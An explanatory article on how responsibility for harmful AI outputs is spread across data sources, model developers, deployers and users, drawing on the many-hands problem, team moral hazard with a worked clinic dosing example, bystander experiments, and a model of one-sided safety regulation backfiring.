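# Diffused responsibility for AI outputs among users, developers and data sources

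## Who contributes to an AI output, and what does it mean to answer for it?

Responsibility for AI outputs is diffused when several people and companies help produce what an AI system writes or decides, and none of them has to answer for the harm it does. This happens because few organisations make an AI product alone. One company trains a general-purpose model on text that millions of other people wrote. Another builds that model into a product, which its customers use at work. If a bad output hurts someone, each of them can truthfully say that others had a part in it. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, call the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

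Diffused responsibility raises two worries. People who expect to share the blame have less reason to spend time or money on making harm less likely, for example by testing a model or checking its output. And whoever oversees the system, such as a manager, regulator or court, may find that nobody has to explain a failure or put it right. Philosophers and political scientists wrote about versions of this problem decades before language models existed.

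### The chain from data source to user

The chain starts with the data sources: authors, website owners, dataset compilers, and the paid annotators who label examples or rate a model's answers. A data source controls its own material and very little else. Someone who wrote a web page about a drug ten years ago knows what the page contains, but has no say in what a model learns from it and will probably never find out that a model was trained on it. Earnings vary widely. Large publishers have sold licences, and Hopkins and colleagues list deals between Meta and Reuters, OpenAI and the Associated Press, and Microsoft and HarperCollins. Someone whose page a crawler copied without a licence gets nothing. Annotators are often low-paid workers in insecure jobs in the Global South, as Cobbe, Veale and Singh point out in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023).

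The developer is the company that trains the general-purpose model. It chooses the training data, sets the tests, and usually runs the model itself, so that customers reach it only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. Cobbe and colleagues write that developers offer this access under standard contracts, with few if any checks on who customers are or what they intend, and charge for each request. The developer therefore earns a little from every use in every trade, and may also get customers' data with which to improve the model. It knows more than anyone else about how the model was made, but rather little about where it is used. Even so, Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026) write in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models* that developers only weakly understand the new capabilities and limitations of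 the models they release.

The deployer adapts the model or builds it into a product or service, and puts it to use. It writes the instructions that steer the model, designs the interface, and decides what checks an output goes through before anyone reads it. It knows its customers' trade and earns the difference between what they pay and what the developer charges. But it typically cannot inspect the inside of the model or the training data. Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, that some deployers, perhaps small ones, lack "the power, access or capability" to deal with every risk.

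The last contributor is the user, who gives the system its instructions or acts on its output. Only the user sees the particular case, such as the patient in the room, and the user often has the last chance to stop an error. The user gains mostly saved effort, and even that is uncertain. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) scribes showed mixed effects on documentation time*, summarises a comparison of two AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. The effect on time was mixed, doctors who used the scribes did somewhat better on measures of burnout, and the notes contained clinically significant inaccuracies.

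One organisation can hold several of these roles. Brown gives the example of a company that makes a tool for finding lung cancer on X-rays and buys a voice-recognition model to transcribe doctors' comments. The company is the developer of one model and the deployer of another, and the hospital that supplies it with patient data is both a data source and a user.

### An invented case: the wrong dose

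In a hypothetical case, a clinic uses a note-writing assistant. The vendor built the assistant on a general-purpose model that another company trained. The training data contained a wrong dose for a drug, and the assistant repeats that dose in a draft note. A clinician approves the note, and the patient takes the drug as written and comes to harm.

The developer could have filtered the medical text or tested the model on doses, the vendor could have compared each dose in a draft with a drug reference, and the clinician could have looked up the dose. So the three main parties whose care matters are the developer, the vendor (as deployer) and the clinic (as user, including the clinician). Whoever first published the wrong dose also contributed, but they may never have heard of the model, so their responsibility is a separate question.

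Real events resemble both the beginning and the end of this invented case. In August 2026, the patient body Healthwatch England found that AI scribes were getting drug names and diagnoses wrong (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*). None of the 27 scribes in use was regulated as a medical device. However, these were transcription errors, and the invented case requires an error from the training data.

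*A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces the meaningless term "vegetative electron microscopy" to the digitisation of two papers from the 1950s, which joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. A mistranslation from Farsi later put the same phrase into a couple of other papers. When Snoswell and colleagues gave several models snippets of the original papers to complete, GPT-3 consistently supplied the nonsense term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The phrase could have entered the models without anyone being careless with an AI system. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a vast collection of scraped web pages, but this is an inference from what outsiders know about each model's training data, since developers keep the exact contents secret.

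### Four meanings of "responsible"

In everyday speech, "responsible" can mean at least four things: having caused a harm, deserving blame for it, owing money for it, or having to explain it. All four often apply to the same party, but the trouble with AI outputs is largely that they apply to different parties.

Causal contribution is the least demanding of the four. The usual test, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson sets out in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), is whether the outcome would have happened without the person's act or omission. If it would not have, that shows only that the person is one cause among many. The people who laid out a bacteriology journal in two columns in the 1950s are among the causes of a false phrase in a modern chatbot's output, but it would be absurd to blame them.

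On the standard view, which Thompson defends, moral responsibility also requires that the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent. An executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without foreseeing that exact mistake, as long as the executive should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. This standard is important for AI because almost everyone can predict that a system will produce some wrong outputs, even though hardly anyone can predict which ones.

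A person can also be to blame when their act fails the but-for test. Suppose two reviewers each approve a faulty product without opening the file, and either approval is enough to release it. Each can say the product would have been released anyway. Thompson answers that if this excuse works for one reviewer, it works for both, and nobody would be responsible for something two people did wrong. He therefore uses an amended test, which counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient act.

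Legal liability is a legal duty to pay, and it can fall on someone who did nothing wrong. An employer may owe damages for a driver's carelessness even if every manager behaved well. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) lists some reasons for holding a party liable for harm it did not directly cause, including wealth, the ability to explain what happened, and a position at the top of a hierarchy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* observes that people frequently confuse responsibility with liability, and that focusing only on compensation leaves out much of what is useful in the broader concept of responsibility.

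Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator or an oversight committee. Under the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which most of this literature adopts, the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. A thorough explanation of events is not accountability if nobody in particular has to face the judgment. The US commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 interviewed hundreds of people and published 567 pages on what had gone wrong, but declined to judge any of the individuals who made the key decisions. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson considers the omission a serious drawback, because an analysis that leaves out individuals gives little guidance to the next official in the same post.

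People can also be blamed for AI outputs they have little real power over. Percy and d'Avila Garcez imagine a human therapist in this position, who stands by while several chatbots give advice and must take over when one of them produces an alarming reply.

In the clinic case, the four meanings can apply to different parties. The person who published the wrong dose, the developer, the vendor and the clinician all helped cause the injury. Which of them deserve blame depends on what each should have known and could have checked. Who pays depends on the law and the contracts between them. The clinic's insurer may settle with the patient while the developer and the vendor never explain to anyone how the dose got through.

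### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Thompson named this "the problem of many hands". He observed that so many officials contribute in so many ways to the decisions of a modern state that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. He thought two familiar answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming the organisation as a whole, both distorted the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask what each person had caused and could have done differently. In a 2017 essay, he conceded that this approach has limits. After an oil spill or a banking crisis, an investigator may assign each person the blame they deserve and still not account for all of the harm.

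Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computing in her 1996 essay *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* retells her account, which finds many hands at several levels. Inside a software company, no one person makes all the development decisions. Separate groups of engineers write separate modules, and some of the code comes from outside. The finished program then depends on other programs and on hardware that can fail by itself. The step closest to an accident is therefore often far from the decision that mattered. In the clinic, the closest step is the clinician's approval, but people at another company chose the training text, perhaps years earlier.

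Nissenbaum saw three more barriers to accountability. Programmers speak of bugs as unavoidable. People blame the computer, which she likened to blaming the bullet in a shooting. Software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for what the products do. Machine learning has made it more plausible to call errors unavoidable, because a statistical system will be wrong some of the time. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* gives the example of a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94 per cent. Its makers can attribute any mistake to the expected 6 per cent of errors, even if better work would have prevented it.

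Cobbe and colleagues argue that the problem has changed since Nissenbaum described it. Her software companies assembled a product from parts, some made by others, and shipped it. In an AI supply chain, each company keeps running its own part and sells access to it as a service, so nobody has overall control, even after the sale. A developer can revise its model, which may change the behaviour of every product built on it, sometimes without the deployer's knowledge.

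They also describe an "accountability horizon", the point in the chain beyond which a participant cannot see. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with, but not much further. Assessing a risk properly requires knowing how the model was made and how people will use it, and in many cases no single company knows both. Unequal bargaining power makes the problem worse. The vendor in the clinic case may depend on the developer for its whole business, while the developer would barely notice losing one vendor, so the developer can offer a take-it-or-leave-it contract that disclaims liability.

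Hopkins and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital case in which a voice-to-text company updates its model. The update improves the model overall but makes it worse at a few medical terms when doctors with certain accents say them. The errors enter patients' records. Another company's model reads those records to estimate the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and it begins to miss high-risk patients. Several hospitals respond by dropping the sepsis company, even though it changed nothing and may not know that the voice-to-text company exists. The voice-to-text company may have no idea that its update did any damage.

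Both of these analyses are based on examples and on how the industry organises itself. They make the pattern believable, but neither measures how often an injured person finds nobody to answer for the harm. Tshilidzi Marwala describes the likely conversation in the United Nations University's *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* (2026). Each party could be telling the truth: the model's developer blames the institution that chose how to apply it, the institution blames its supplier, a manager blames the algorithm's recommendation, and the supplier blames the training data.

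### The responsibility gap

This problem is easily confused with a different one, which Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, described in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the premise that people can fairly answer only for what they control. This causes no difficulty with an ordinary machine, because the operator can learn from the manual what it will do. The operator therefore answers for the results as long as the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer answers if it doesn't.

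Machines that learn make responsibility harder to assign. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how hard each crossing was, and uses those records to steer. It falls into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer chose a suitable method and implemented it correctly, but the vehicle's route depended on data it collected after landing. Matthias gives a similar example of a self-adjusting lift that leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor. In such cases, he argues, nobody had enough control to be at fault, and it would be unjust to pretend that somebody did.

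In the clinic case, by contrast, the wrong dose was in the training data before the clinic switched the assistant on, and three parties each had a plausible way to catch it. Several of them may be at fault, but it is difficult to get any of them to answer for it. Matthias considers having a human expert check the machine's work, and rejects the idea only because his example, a cancer-detecting system, is meant for remote places that, unlike the clinic, have no expert available. The American Medical Association takes a similar position in an issue brief described in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). It gives physicians, AI developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities and wants each to be accountable for its own part.

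Still, the boundary between the two problems is blurry. Percy and d'Avila Garcez compare searching for errors in fluent machine-written text to looking for discoloured pixels in a photograph, a task for which human attention is badly suited. If the clinician had two minutes to approve forty notes, there was little real expert check. And some wrong outputs would get past even a careful developer, vendor and clinician. Matthias is right about those outputs, and the remaining question is who bears the cost. He mentions taxation and insurance as ways societies already spread the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Harm that a filter, a dose check or a second look would have prevented needs separate treatment, because who bears the cost of it can affect whether anyone checks.

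## Why does sharing a loss make each contributor take less care?

In *Production, Information Costs and Economic Organization* (1972), the economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz describe two men loading heavy cargo onto trucks. Anyone can weigh what the pair loaded in a day, but the total doesn't show how much each man lifted. If they split the pay equally, a man who slacks gets all the extra rest but loses only half the pay that his slacking costs. Economists call such joint work team production. The slacking is a form of moral hazard, which means taking less care because others bear part of the loss and cannot see one's effort.

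The companies behind an AI product are in a similar position, except that they share a loss rather than pay. In the clinic case, everyone can see that the patient was harmed, but it is much harder to see how thoroughly the developer filtered its medical text, how well the vendor tested its software, or whether the clinician read the note before approving it. Some of this effort leaves traces, but the simplest case to start with is one where nobody can see any of it.

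### Holmström's theorem

Alchian and Demsetz thought the solution was a monitor who watches the workers and keeps whatever is left after paying them. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström asked whether a team that nobody watches could divide its output so that everyone still works efficiently, meaning up to the point where the burden of more effort would outweigh what it adds. He proved that this is impossible if the shares must add up exactly to what the team produced, a condition called budget balance.

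*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of notes on Holmström's paper, lists the assumptions. The team has at least two members, who care only about their own money and effort. Each extra unit of a member's effort always raises output, but by no more than the previous unit did, and it costs that member at least as much as the previous unit. Output and costs both change smoothly, and the best result for the team requires some effort from everyone. Pay can depend only on total output. Under these assumptions, no budget-balanced rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium, a situation where nobody gains by changing their own effort while the others keep theirs the same.

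The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let y be the output, eᵢ the effort of member i, cᵢ(eᵢ) the cost of that effort, and sᵢ(y) the member's share. For the team, effort is efficient when the last unit adds exactly as much as it costs:

∂y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ)

But the member receives only a share of what the effort adds, and so stops when

sᵢ′(y) · ∂y/∂eᵢ = cᵢ′(eᵢ)

Both equations can hold only if sᵢ′(y) = 1, so each member must receive the whole value of the last unit of output. However, if the shares always add up to y, their slopes must add up to 1:

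s₁′(y) + s₂′(y) + … + sₙ′(y) = 1

Two or more members cannot each have a slope of 1.

Border calls this argument a "fake proof" because it covers only smooth rules, and a team might prefer a rule with a jump, such as a bonus for reaching a target. His full proof covers both kinds. Suppose output falls short by a small amount, say 1. Near the efficient point, a member who causes this shortfall saves about 1 in effort, so only a penalty of about 1 or more will deter them. Nobody knows who caused it, so the rule has to take about 1 from each of the n members, or about n in total. But a balanced rule can take only 1 in total, because that is all the team has lost.

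### The clinic case in numbers

Suppose that the patient's injury costs 1,000 and has a probability of 0.40 if nobody takes any care. Each unit of care by the developer, the vendor or the clinic lowers that probability by 0.01. A party that takes x units of care pays x²/2, so each unit costs more than the last. The first costs 0.5 and the tenth costs 9.5. The parties judge a risk by its average cost. All these numbers are invented.

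A unit of care reduces the expected harm by 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, whoever takes it. The total cost to everyone, harm and care together, is therefore

400 − 10(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) + (x₁² + x₂² + x₃²)/2

When each party takes x units of care, a little more care costs that party x per unit and saves 10 per unit. The total is therefore lowest when x = 10 for all three. Their 30 units of care reduce the probability of harm to 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, leaving an expected harm of 100. Each party spends 10²/2 = 50 on care, or 150 between them, so the total is 250.

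Now let each party pay a third of the loss. The developer's own expected bill is

⅓ × [400 − 10(x₁ + x₂ + x₃)] + x₁²/2

Another unit of care still prevents 10 of expected harm, but it saves the developer only 3.33. The developer stops at x₁ = 3.33, and the vendor and the clinic do the same. Together they take ten units of care instead of thirty. The probability of harm is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30, so the expected harm is 300. The care costs 3 × 3.33²/2 = 16.67, which brings the total to about 317.

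| | Care by each party | Probability of harm | Expected harm | Cost of care | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No care | 0 | 40% | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Equal thirds of the loss | 3.33 | 30% | 300 | 16.67 | 316.67 |
| Efficient care | 10 | 10% | 100 | 150 | 250 |

Sharing the loss achieves a little over half of the possible saving, so it is much better than letting everyone escape the loss. But the patient is three times as likely to be harmed as under efficient care, and the three parties are also worse off. Each expects to pay 105.56, but would expect to pay 83.33 if all three took ten units of care.

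They might promise one another to take ten units of care each, but the promise means little if they can't check whether it is kept. If the developer and the vendor keep it and the clinic drops to 3.33 units, the clinic saves 44.44 on care. Expected harm rises by 66.67, but the clinic pays only 22.22 of that, so it gains 22.22 overall while each of the others loses 22.22. In this example, the clinic's best choice is 3.33 units whether or not it trusts the others.

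Negotiating different percentages doesn't help much either. If the developer bears 50 per cent of the loss, the vendor 30 and the clinic 20, they take 5, 3 and 2 units of care. The total is again ten units, and the total cost is 319. Each party takes one unit of care for every 100 by which the injury would leave it worse off. Under a balanced rule, these amounts add up to 1,000, the cost of the injury, so the rule can produce at most ten units of care as long as nobody profits from the injury. To produce thirty, the rule would have to make each party face the full 1,000. One injury would then cost the three of them 3,000, and someone outside the group would have to collect the extra 2,000. Holmström's solution was to give up budget balance in roughly this way.

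The gap also grows as the chain gets longer. With two parties, the total cost is 300 under efficient care and 325 under equal sharing. With four, it is 200 and 312.5. Each company that joins could contribute ten more units of worthwhile care, but sharing the loss still produces only ten units in total. Rasmusen and Zenger (1990), in *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, reach a related conclusion about employees, that small teams can have more efficient incentive contracts than large ones when an employer sees only joint output. They found that US labour survey data were consistent with this.

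### When a balanced rule can work

Some economists think the theorem made shared work look worse than it is. In *Efficient and Nearly Efficient Partnerships*, Legros and Matthews (1992) worked out exactly when partners can be fully efficient with a balanced budget. One such case is work in which the smallest contribution determines the output. Withdrawing a faulty version of a model might be like this, because the developer has to announce the fault, the vendor has to install the replacement, and the clinic has to stop using the old version. Extra effort by one of them is wasted unless the others match it. A slightly faster withdrawal is therefore worthwhile only if its value covers the extra effort of all three, and that value can be divided so that each party's share covers its own effort, which is enough to motivate it. Catching a wrong dose is different, because the developer's filter,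 the vendor's dose check or the clinician's second look could each catch it alone.

Legros and Matthews also show that balanced rules usually work when partners choose between a few separate levels of effort rather than from a continuous scale. *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships* (Legros, 1989) helps explain why. Partners can be fully efficient whenever they can identify someone who did not shirk. Suppose that skipping a test costs the team 7 and skipping a final check costs it 5. A shortfall of 5 shows that the person responsible for the test did it, so the person responsible for the check can pay them a fine. The budget balances because the money stays in the team.

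With a continuous scale of effort, partners can still get close to efficiency if they occasionally choose an inefficient level of effort at random. In Legros's example, two partners produce the sum of their efforts, and efficient effort is 1 each. The first partner usually supplies 1 but occasionally 0, while the second usually supplies 1 but occasionally 2. If output falls below 1, the second partner must have done too little and pays the first a large fine. If output exceeds 3, the first partner must have departed from the plan and pays the second. These fines deter cheating only because each partner thinks the other might be choosing an inefficient level of effort. Legros and Matthews find that how close partners can get to full efficiency depends on how much liability they can bear. A small vendor may not be able to bear much, and a developer could hardly defend a policy of skipping its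 safety tests at random.

A more basic obstacle in the clinic case is that an injury either happens or it doesn't. In *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe an example by Radner, Myerson and Maskin (1986) with the same feature. Two partners each work or shirk. Output is either high or low, and both are possible whatever the partners do, so low output never proves that either partner shirked. Even if the partners play this game repeatedly and care a great deal about the future, every equilibrium falls short of efficiency by at least some fixed amount.

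More information about the result can help a lot. *Joint Production in Teams*, a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, gives a condition for when efficient, budget-balanced pay is generally possible. The number of separate dimensions of output must be greater than the total number of choices the members make divided by one less than the number of members. Three parties who each make one choice give 3/2, so they would need two dimensions. The condition doesn't transfer directly to a yes-or-no injury, but it suggests that a second measurement would be useful, such as whether the dose was already wrong when the vendor's software received it. *Efficient Tournaments within Teams*, by Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer, requires even less information. In their model, a partial and unreliable ranking of who tried hardest is enough to get efficient effort from everyone while the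 partners keep all the money.

Contributors' dislike of risk also affects how much care they take. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, studied a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when the result is bad. If members are risk-averse, this can produce efficient effort in more circumstances than any other balanced contract. A hospital seems unlikely to sign one, since it might have to pay a heavy penalty to a careless software company for an injury the hospital had done everything to prevent.

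In practice, most partners rely on the prospect of working together again to discourage shirking. If one shirks today, the others may shirk tomorrow or refuse to work with them. *Teams, Repeated Tasks, and Implicit Incentives* (Arya, Fellingham and Glover, 1997) shows that when managers repeat a task, incentives they give each other can replace some of those in their contracts. Judging the managers by a joint result can even be useful, because it gives each of them a reason to watch the others and a way to punish them.

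Legros points out that the models of repeated partnerships he reviewed assume the same game goes on forever, whereas real partners leave and newcomers join. Partners who watch one another must also be able to judge each other's work, which he notes is hard even for lawyers in the same firm, whose activities are on record. A vendor knows even less about a developer's work and has little to threaten the developer with. Reputation has a similar weakness because customers need to know whom to avoid, and in the hypothetical case of the missed sepsis patients, the hospitals dropped the company that had changed nothing.

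The theorem also assumes that everyone knows what efficient effort would be. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) illustrates what this leaves out with professional cycling, where riders know things about their own fitness that their teammates don't. The sprinter Mark Cavendish has complained of a team working for an unwell leader on a day when Cavendish was strong. A developer may likewise know that its model is weak on children's doses while the clinic spends its time checking adults' doses.

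### Students who shared their earnings

Nalbantian and Schotter (1997), in *Productivity Under Group Incentives*, tested whether people behave as the calculation predicts, using 408 undergraduates at New York University. In the main experiments, students in anonymous groups of six each typed a number between 0 and 100 into a computer to represent their effort. A number e cost its owner e²/100. The computer added up the six numbers, added a random amount between −40 and +40, and multiplied the result by 1.5 to get the group's revenue. After each round, students saw their own number and the group's output, but not the other members' numbers. They played 25 rounds under one pay scheme and then 25 under another, and earned about $14 to $15 on average.

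Under the simplest scheme, the group divided its revenue equally. Each extra unit of effort brought in 1.5, so the efficient choice was 75, where another unit also cost 1.5. But the student who made the effort received only a sixth of the 1.5, so a purely selfish student would choose 12.5 whatever the others did. The calculation is the same as in the clinic example, with six parties instead of three.

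In the groups that began with this scheme, average effort fell from 34.86 in the first round, a little under half of the efficient level, to 18.63 by the 25th. This took the students most of the way to the selfish prediction. Many of them seem to have started out willing to cooperate and given up as they watched the group's output fall, although the experiment doesn't show what they were thinking.

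Nalbantian and Schotter also tried schemes that should work better. One gave students their shares of the revenue only if the group reached a target, and otherwise a very low fixed payment. In theory, nobody had a reason to change if everyone chose 75, but groups that missed the target often enough tended to give up, and their output collapsed. When two teams of six competed and the losing team had to hand over part of its revenue, average output was higher than under any of the target schemes.

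The clearest result came from checking individuals, though only 30 students took part in that experiment. Each student earned 112.5 points unless the computer checked them and found an effort below 75, in which case they earned 18.75. Choosing zero instead of 75 saved 56.25 points of effort but put 93.75 at risk. With a 70 per cent chance of a check, the expected penalty was about 66 points, more than the saving, and the typical student chose 75. With a 30 per cent chance, the expected penalty was about 28 points, less than the saving, and students who had just come from the 70 per cent version cut their effort almost to zero. Those who started with the 30 per cent version were less consistent, and their median effort occasionally rose above zero.

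These students were strangers who could not talk to each other, and Nalbantian and Schotter admit that a workplace is different. They cite evidence that communication greatly changes how people behave in similar experiments. Most of the field studies they review found that group incentives raised productivity, although many had weak methods. Colleagues can see who is slacking and make life unpleasant for them. A developer and a clinic that have never spoken are probably closer to the students. But the students had only their own money to think about, while a clinician may take care because there is a patient in the room.

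### Bystanders and a different kind of diffusion

Psychologists use the phrase "diffusion of responsibility" for something else. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, tested whether people are slower to help when they think others could help too. Students sat alone in small rooms and joined an intercom discussion, supposedly about personal problems at college. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and later began to stammer, choke and plead for help. Some students believed that only they could hear him, while others believed that one or four other people were also listening.

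Of the 13 students who thought they were alone with the victim, 85 per cent reported the seizure before his microphone cut off. Of the 26 who thought one other person was listening, 62 per cent did, and of the 13 who thought four others were listening, only 31 per cent did. The average response times for the three groups were 52, 93 and 166 seconds.

Darley and Latané began their paper with the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, which 38 witnesses had supposedly watched without calling the police. That account was inaccurate. According to *Bystander Apathy*, an online psychology text, the researchers who publicised its errors in 2007 stressed that the experiments were still valid.

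Darley and Latané suggest three reasons why a bystander might hold back: the duty to help seems to belong to everybody, any blame will be spread thinly, and somebody else may already have acted. The second is close to Holmström's reasoning, although the experiment involved no money or shared loss. The other two depend on what a person feels or believes about the rest of the group. Such beliefs make no difference in the clinic calculation, because 3.33 units is a party's cheapest choice even if it knows that the other two are doing nothing. The bystanders also don't appear to have been calculating. Many who never left their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students in the larger groups said that the presence of other people had made no difference to what they did.

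Extra bystanders gave the victim more chances of getting help, but each one was less likely to help, and the two effects roughly offset each other. Darley and Latané give a formula for the chance that at least one person in a group helps, if each decides separately. Applied to their figures for the moment when the victim's voice cut off, it gives 85 per cent for one bystander, 86 per cent for two and 84 per cent for five. The groups of five did worse early on. After 45 seconds, nobody in them had helped, while a lone bystander had helped in about half of the cases.

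Both mechanisms could operate in the same clinic. The managers who decide how much time clinicians get to check each note weigh the cost of that time against the clinic's share of a possible loss, so a larger share would give them a reason to allow more time. But a clinician approving the fortieth note of the day may assume that the software has already checked the dose, and changing who pays for an injury might not affect that assumption.

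## What happens when a safety rule binds only one company in the chain?

A regulator can change who pays for an injury, and it can also require a minimum of care in advance. In the clinic case, it might set a safety standard only for the vendor's finished assistant, because the vendor knows that clinicians will use it to record doses. The company that trained the underlying model would have no standard to meet. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2026), in *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation*, show that a rule like this can make a product less safe than no rule at all. The model's developer knows that the vendor has to meet the standard anyway, so it may leave the safety work to the vendor.

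In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer offers an analogy with restaurants. If the law made restaurants inspect every ingredient but required nothing of their suppliers, the suppliers might relax their own quality controls. The result this analogy illustrates comes from a mathematical model, not from observing companies.

### A game between a developer and a deployer

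In the model, a product has two qualities, performance and safety. Performance is how well it does its job. Safety stands for any investment that makes harm less likely or less severe. The game has four steps:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for each company: θ₀ for the developer and θ₁ for the deployer. A floor of zero means no rule.
2. The developer builds a model with performance α₀ and safety β₀.
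3. The deployer raises these to α₁ and β₁. It cannot lower either of them.
4. The product earns revenue r(α₁, β₁). The developer gets a share δ of it, and the deployer gets the rest.

Each company's utility is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

U(developer) = δ · r(α₁, β₁) − φ₀(α₀, β₀)

U(deployer) = (1 − δ) · r(α₁, β₁) − φ₁(α₁, β₁; α₀, β₀)

φ₀ is the developer's cost, and φ₁ is the deployer's cost of raising the product from the developer's levels to the final ones. The rules require β₀ ≥ θ₀ and β₁ ≥ θ₁. Either company can withdraw, which leaves both with nothing. Customers pay more for a safer product, so both companies want safety, but each would prefer the other to pay for it.

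In the main example, the companies split the revenue equally, and each unit of performance or safety adds 1 to it. A company's cost is the square of what it adds to each quality:

U(developer) = ½(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

U(deployer) = ½(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

The costs of performance and safety don't affect each other here. Both companies add 0.25 of performance under all the rules in the table below, so only safety differs between them.

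### How a weak floor lowers safety

Without a rule, each additional unit of safety is worth 0.5 to the deployer. Once it has added x units, adding slightly more costs 2x per unit, so it stops at 0.25, where the cost equals the benefit. The developer faces the same calculation and also adds 0.25, which gives the finished product a safety level of 0.50.

Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer alone to ensure that the product's safety is at least 0.40. The product already exceeds this, but the rule lets the developer stop investing without safety falling below 0.40. If the developer keeps investing 0.25, the deployer brings the product to 0.50 as before. The developer then earns 0.25 from safety and pays 0.0625 for it, which leaves 0.1875. If it invests nothing, the deployer must still reach 0.40, so the developer earns 0.20 and pays nothing. It therefore stops investing in safety.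 The deployer's investment rises from 0.25 to 0.40, but the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

Without the rule, the developer couldn't have gained from this. If the developer had invested nothing, the deployer would still have added only 0.25, and the developer would have earned 0.125 from safety. The floor guarantees that the deployer will fill most of the gap.

The developer earns more by doing nothing whenever 0.5 × θ₁ exceeds 0.1875, that is, when the floor is above 0.375. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 make the product less safe than it would be without a rule, and lower floors change nothing. Floors above 0.50 make it safer, but the deployer does all the safety work until the floor reaches 0.75. At that point the deployer's profit is zero, and any higher floor forces the developer to put more into the product to keep the deployer from withdrawing.

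The range of floors that backfire widens as the developer's share of the revenue grows, because a developer with a larger share was already doing more of the safety work and so has more to cut. With the same costs, the range starts at 0.45 if the developer keeps 20 per cent of the revenue and at 0.30 if it keeps 80 per cent.

### Why floors for both companies can raise both profits

A unit of safety is worth 1 to the two companies together, but each receives only half of that. As in Holmström's theorem, each therefore adds too little safety even for the companies' own interests. Their combined profit would be highest if each added 0.50, bringing the product's safety to 1.00.

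As in the clinic example, a promise alone to do this would not hold. If the developer invested 0.50, the deployer would gain 0.0625 by adding only 0.25. A floor of 0.50 for the developer and 1.00 for the deployer keeps both to the bargain. Economists call this a commitment device, a restriction that benefits people by stopping them from breaking a promise.

Putting four different rules into the formulas gives these results:

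| Rule | Developer's safety investment | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Deployer only, floor 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.3875 | 0.2275 |
| Developer only, floor 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.3125 | 0.50 |
| Both, floors 0.50 and 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |

A safety floor for the developer alone never backfires in this model, but in the example it leaves the developer worse off and gives the deployer a free benefit. Setting floors for both companies doubles the product's safety and raises each company's profit by about a sixth.

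This might help explain why some AI companies have asked for regulation. But the developer also gains a little from a weak minimum standard for the deployer, so its support for a rule is poor evidence that the rule will improve safety.

### How general is the result?

Laufer and colleagues solved the main example for 105,651 pairs of floors, in steps of 0.005. They found one region where the product was less safe than without regulation and another where both companies earned more. Some floors were so demanding that the companies withdrew. Every run used the same costs and the same equal split, so the results cover only one case.

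Laufer and colleagues also ran 49,686 games with different revenue splits to see whether the companies could avoid the problem by negotiating. The companies chose a split after learning the rule but before investing. Some floors backfired under each of the three standard bargaining models they tried. The floors that backfired covered a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while a wider range of floors benefited both companies.

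The proof covers games with one developer, one deployer and quadratic costs. Adding a units of performance and b units of safety costs a company

c_αα a² + 2c_αβ ab + c_ββ b²

The middle term describes how the two kinds of work interact. If c_αβ is negative, doing both together is cheaper than doing them separately, and if it is positive, each makes the other more expensive. Let r_α and r_β be the revenue from a unit of performance and a unit of safety. Some floor on the deployer alone will backfire if, for both companies,

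c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β)

This condition always holds when work on performance and work on safety are independent or help each other. When they interfere, it holds as long as the interference stays below a limit. Under this condition, both companies would invest in performance and safety even without a rule. If they would invest nothing in safety without a rule, a safety floor could not reduce that investment.

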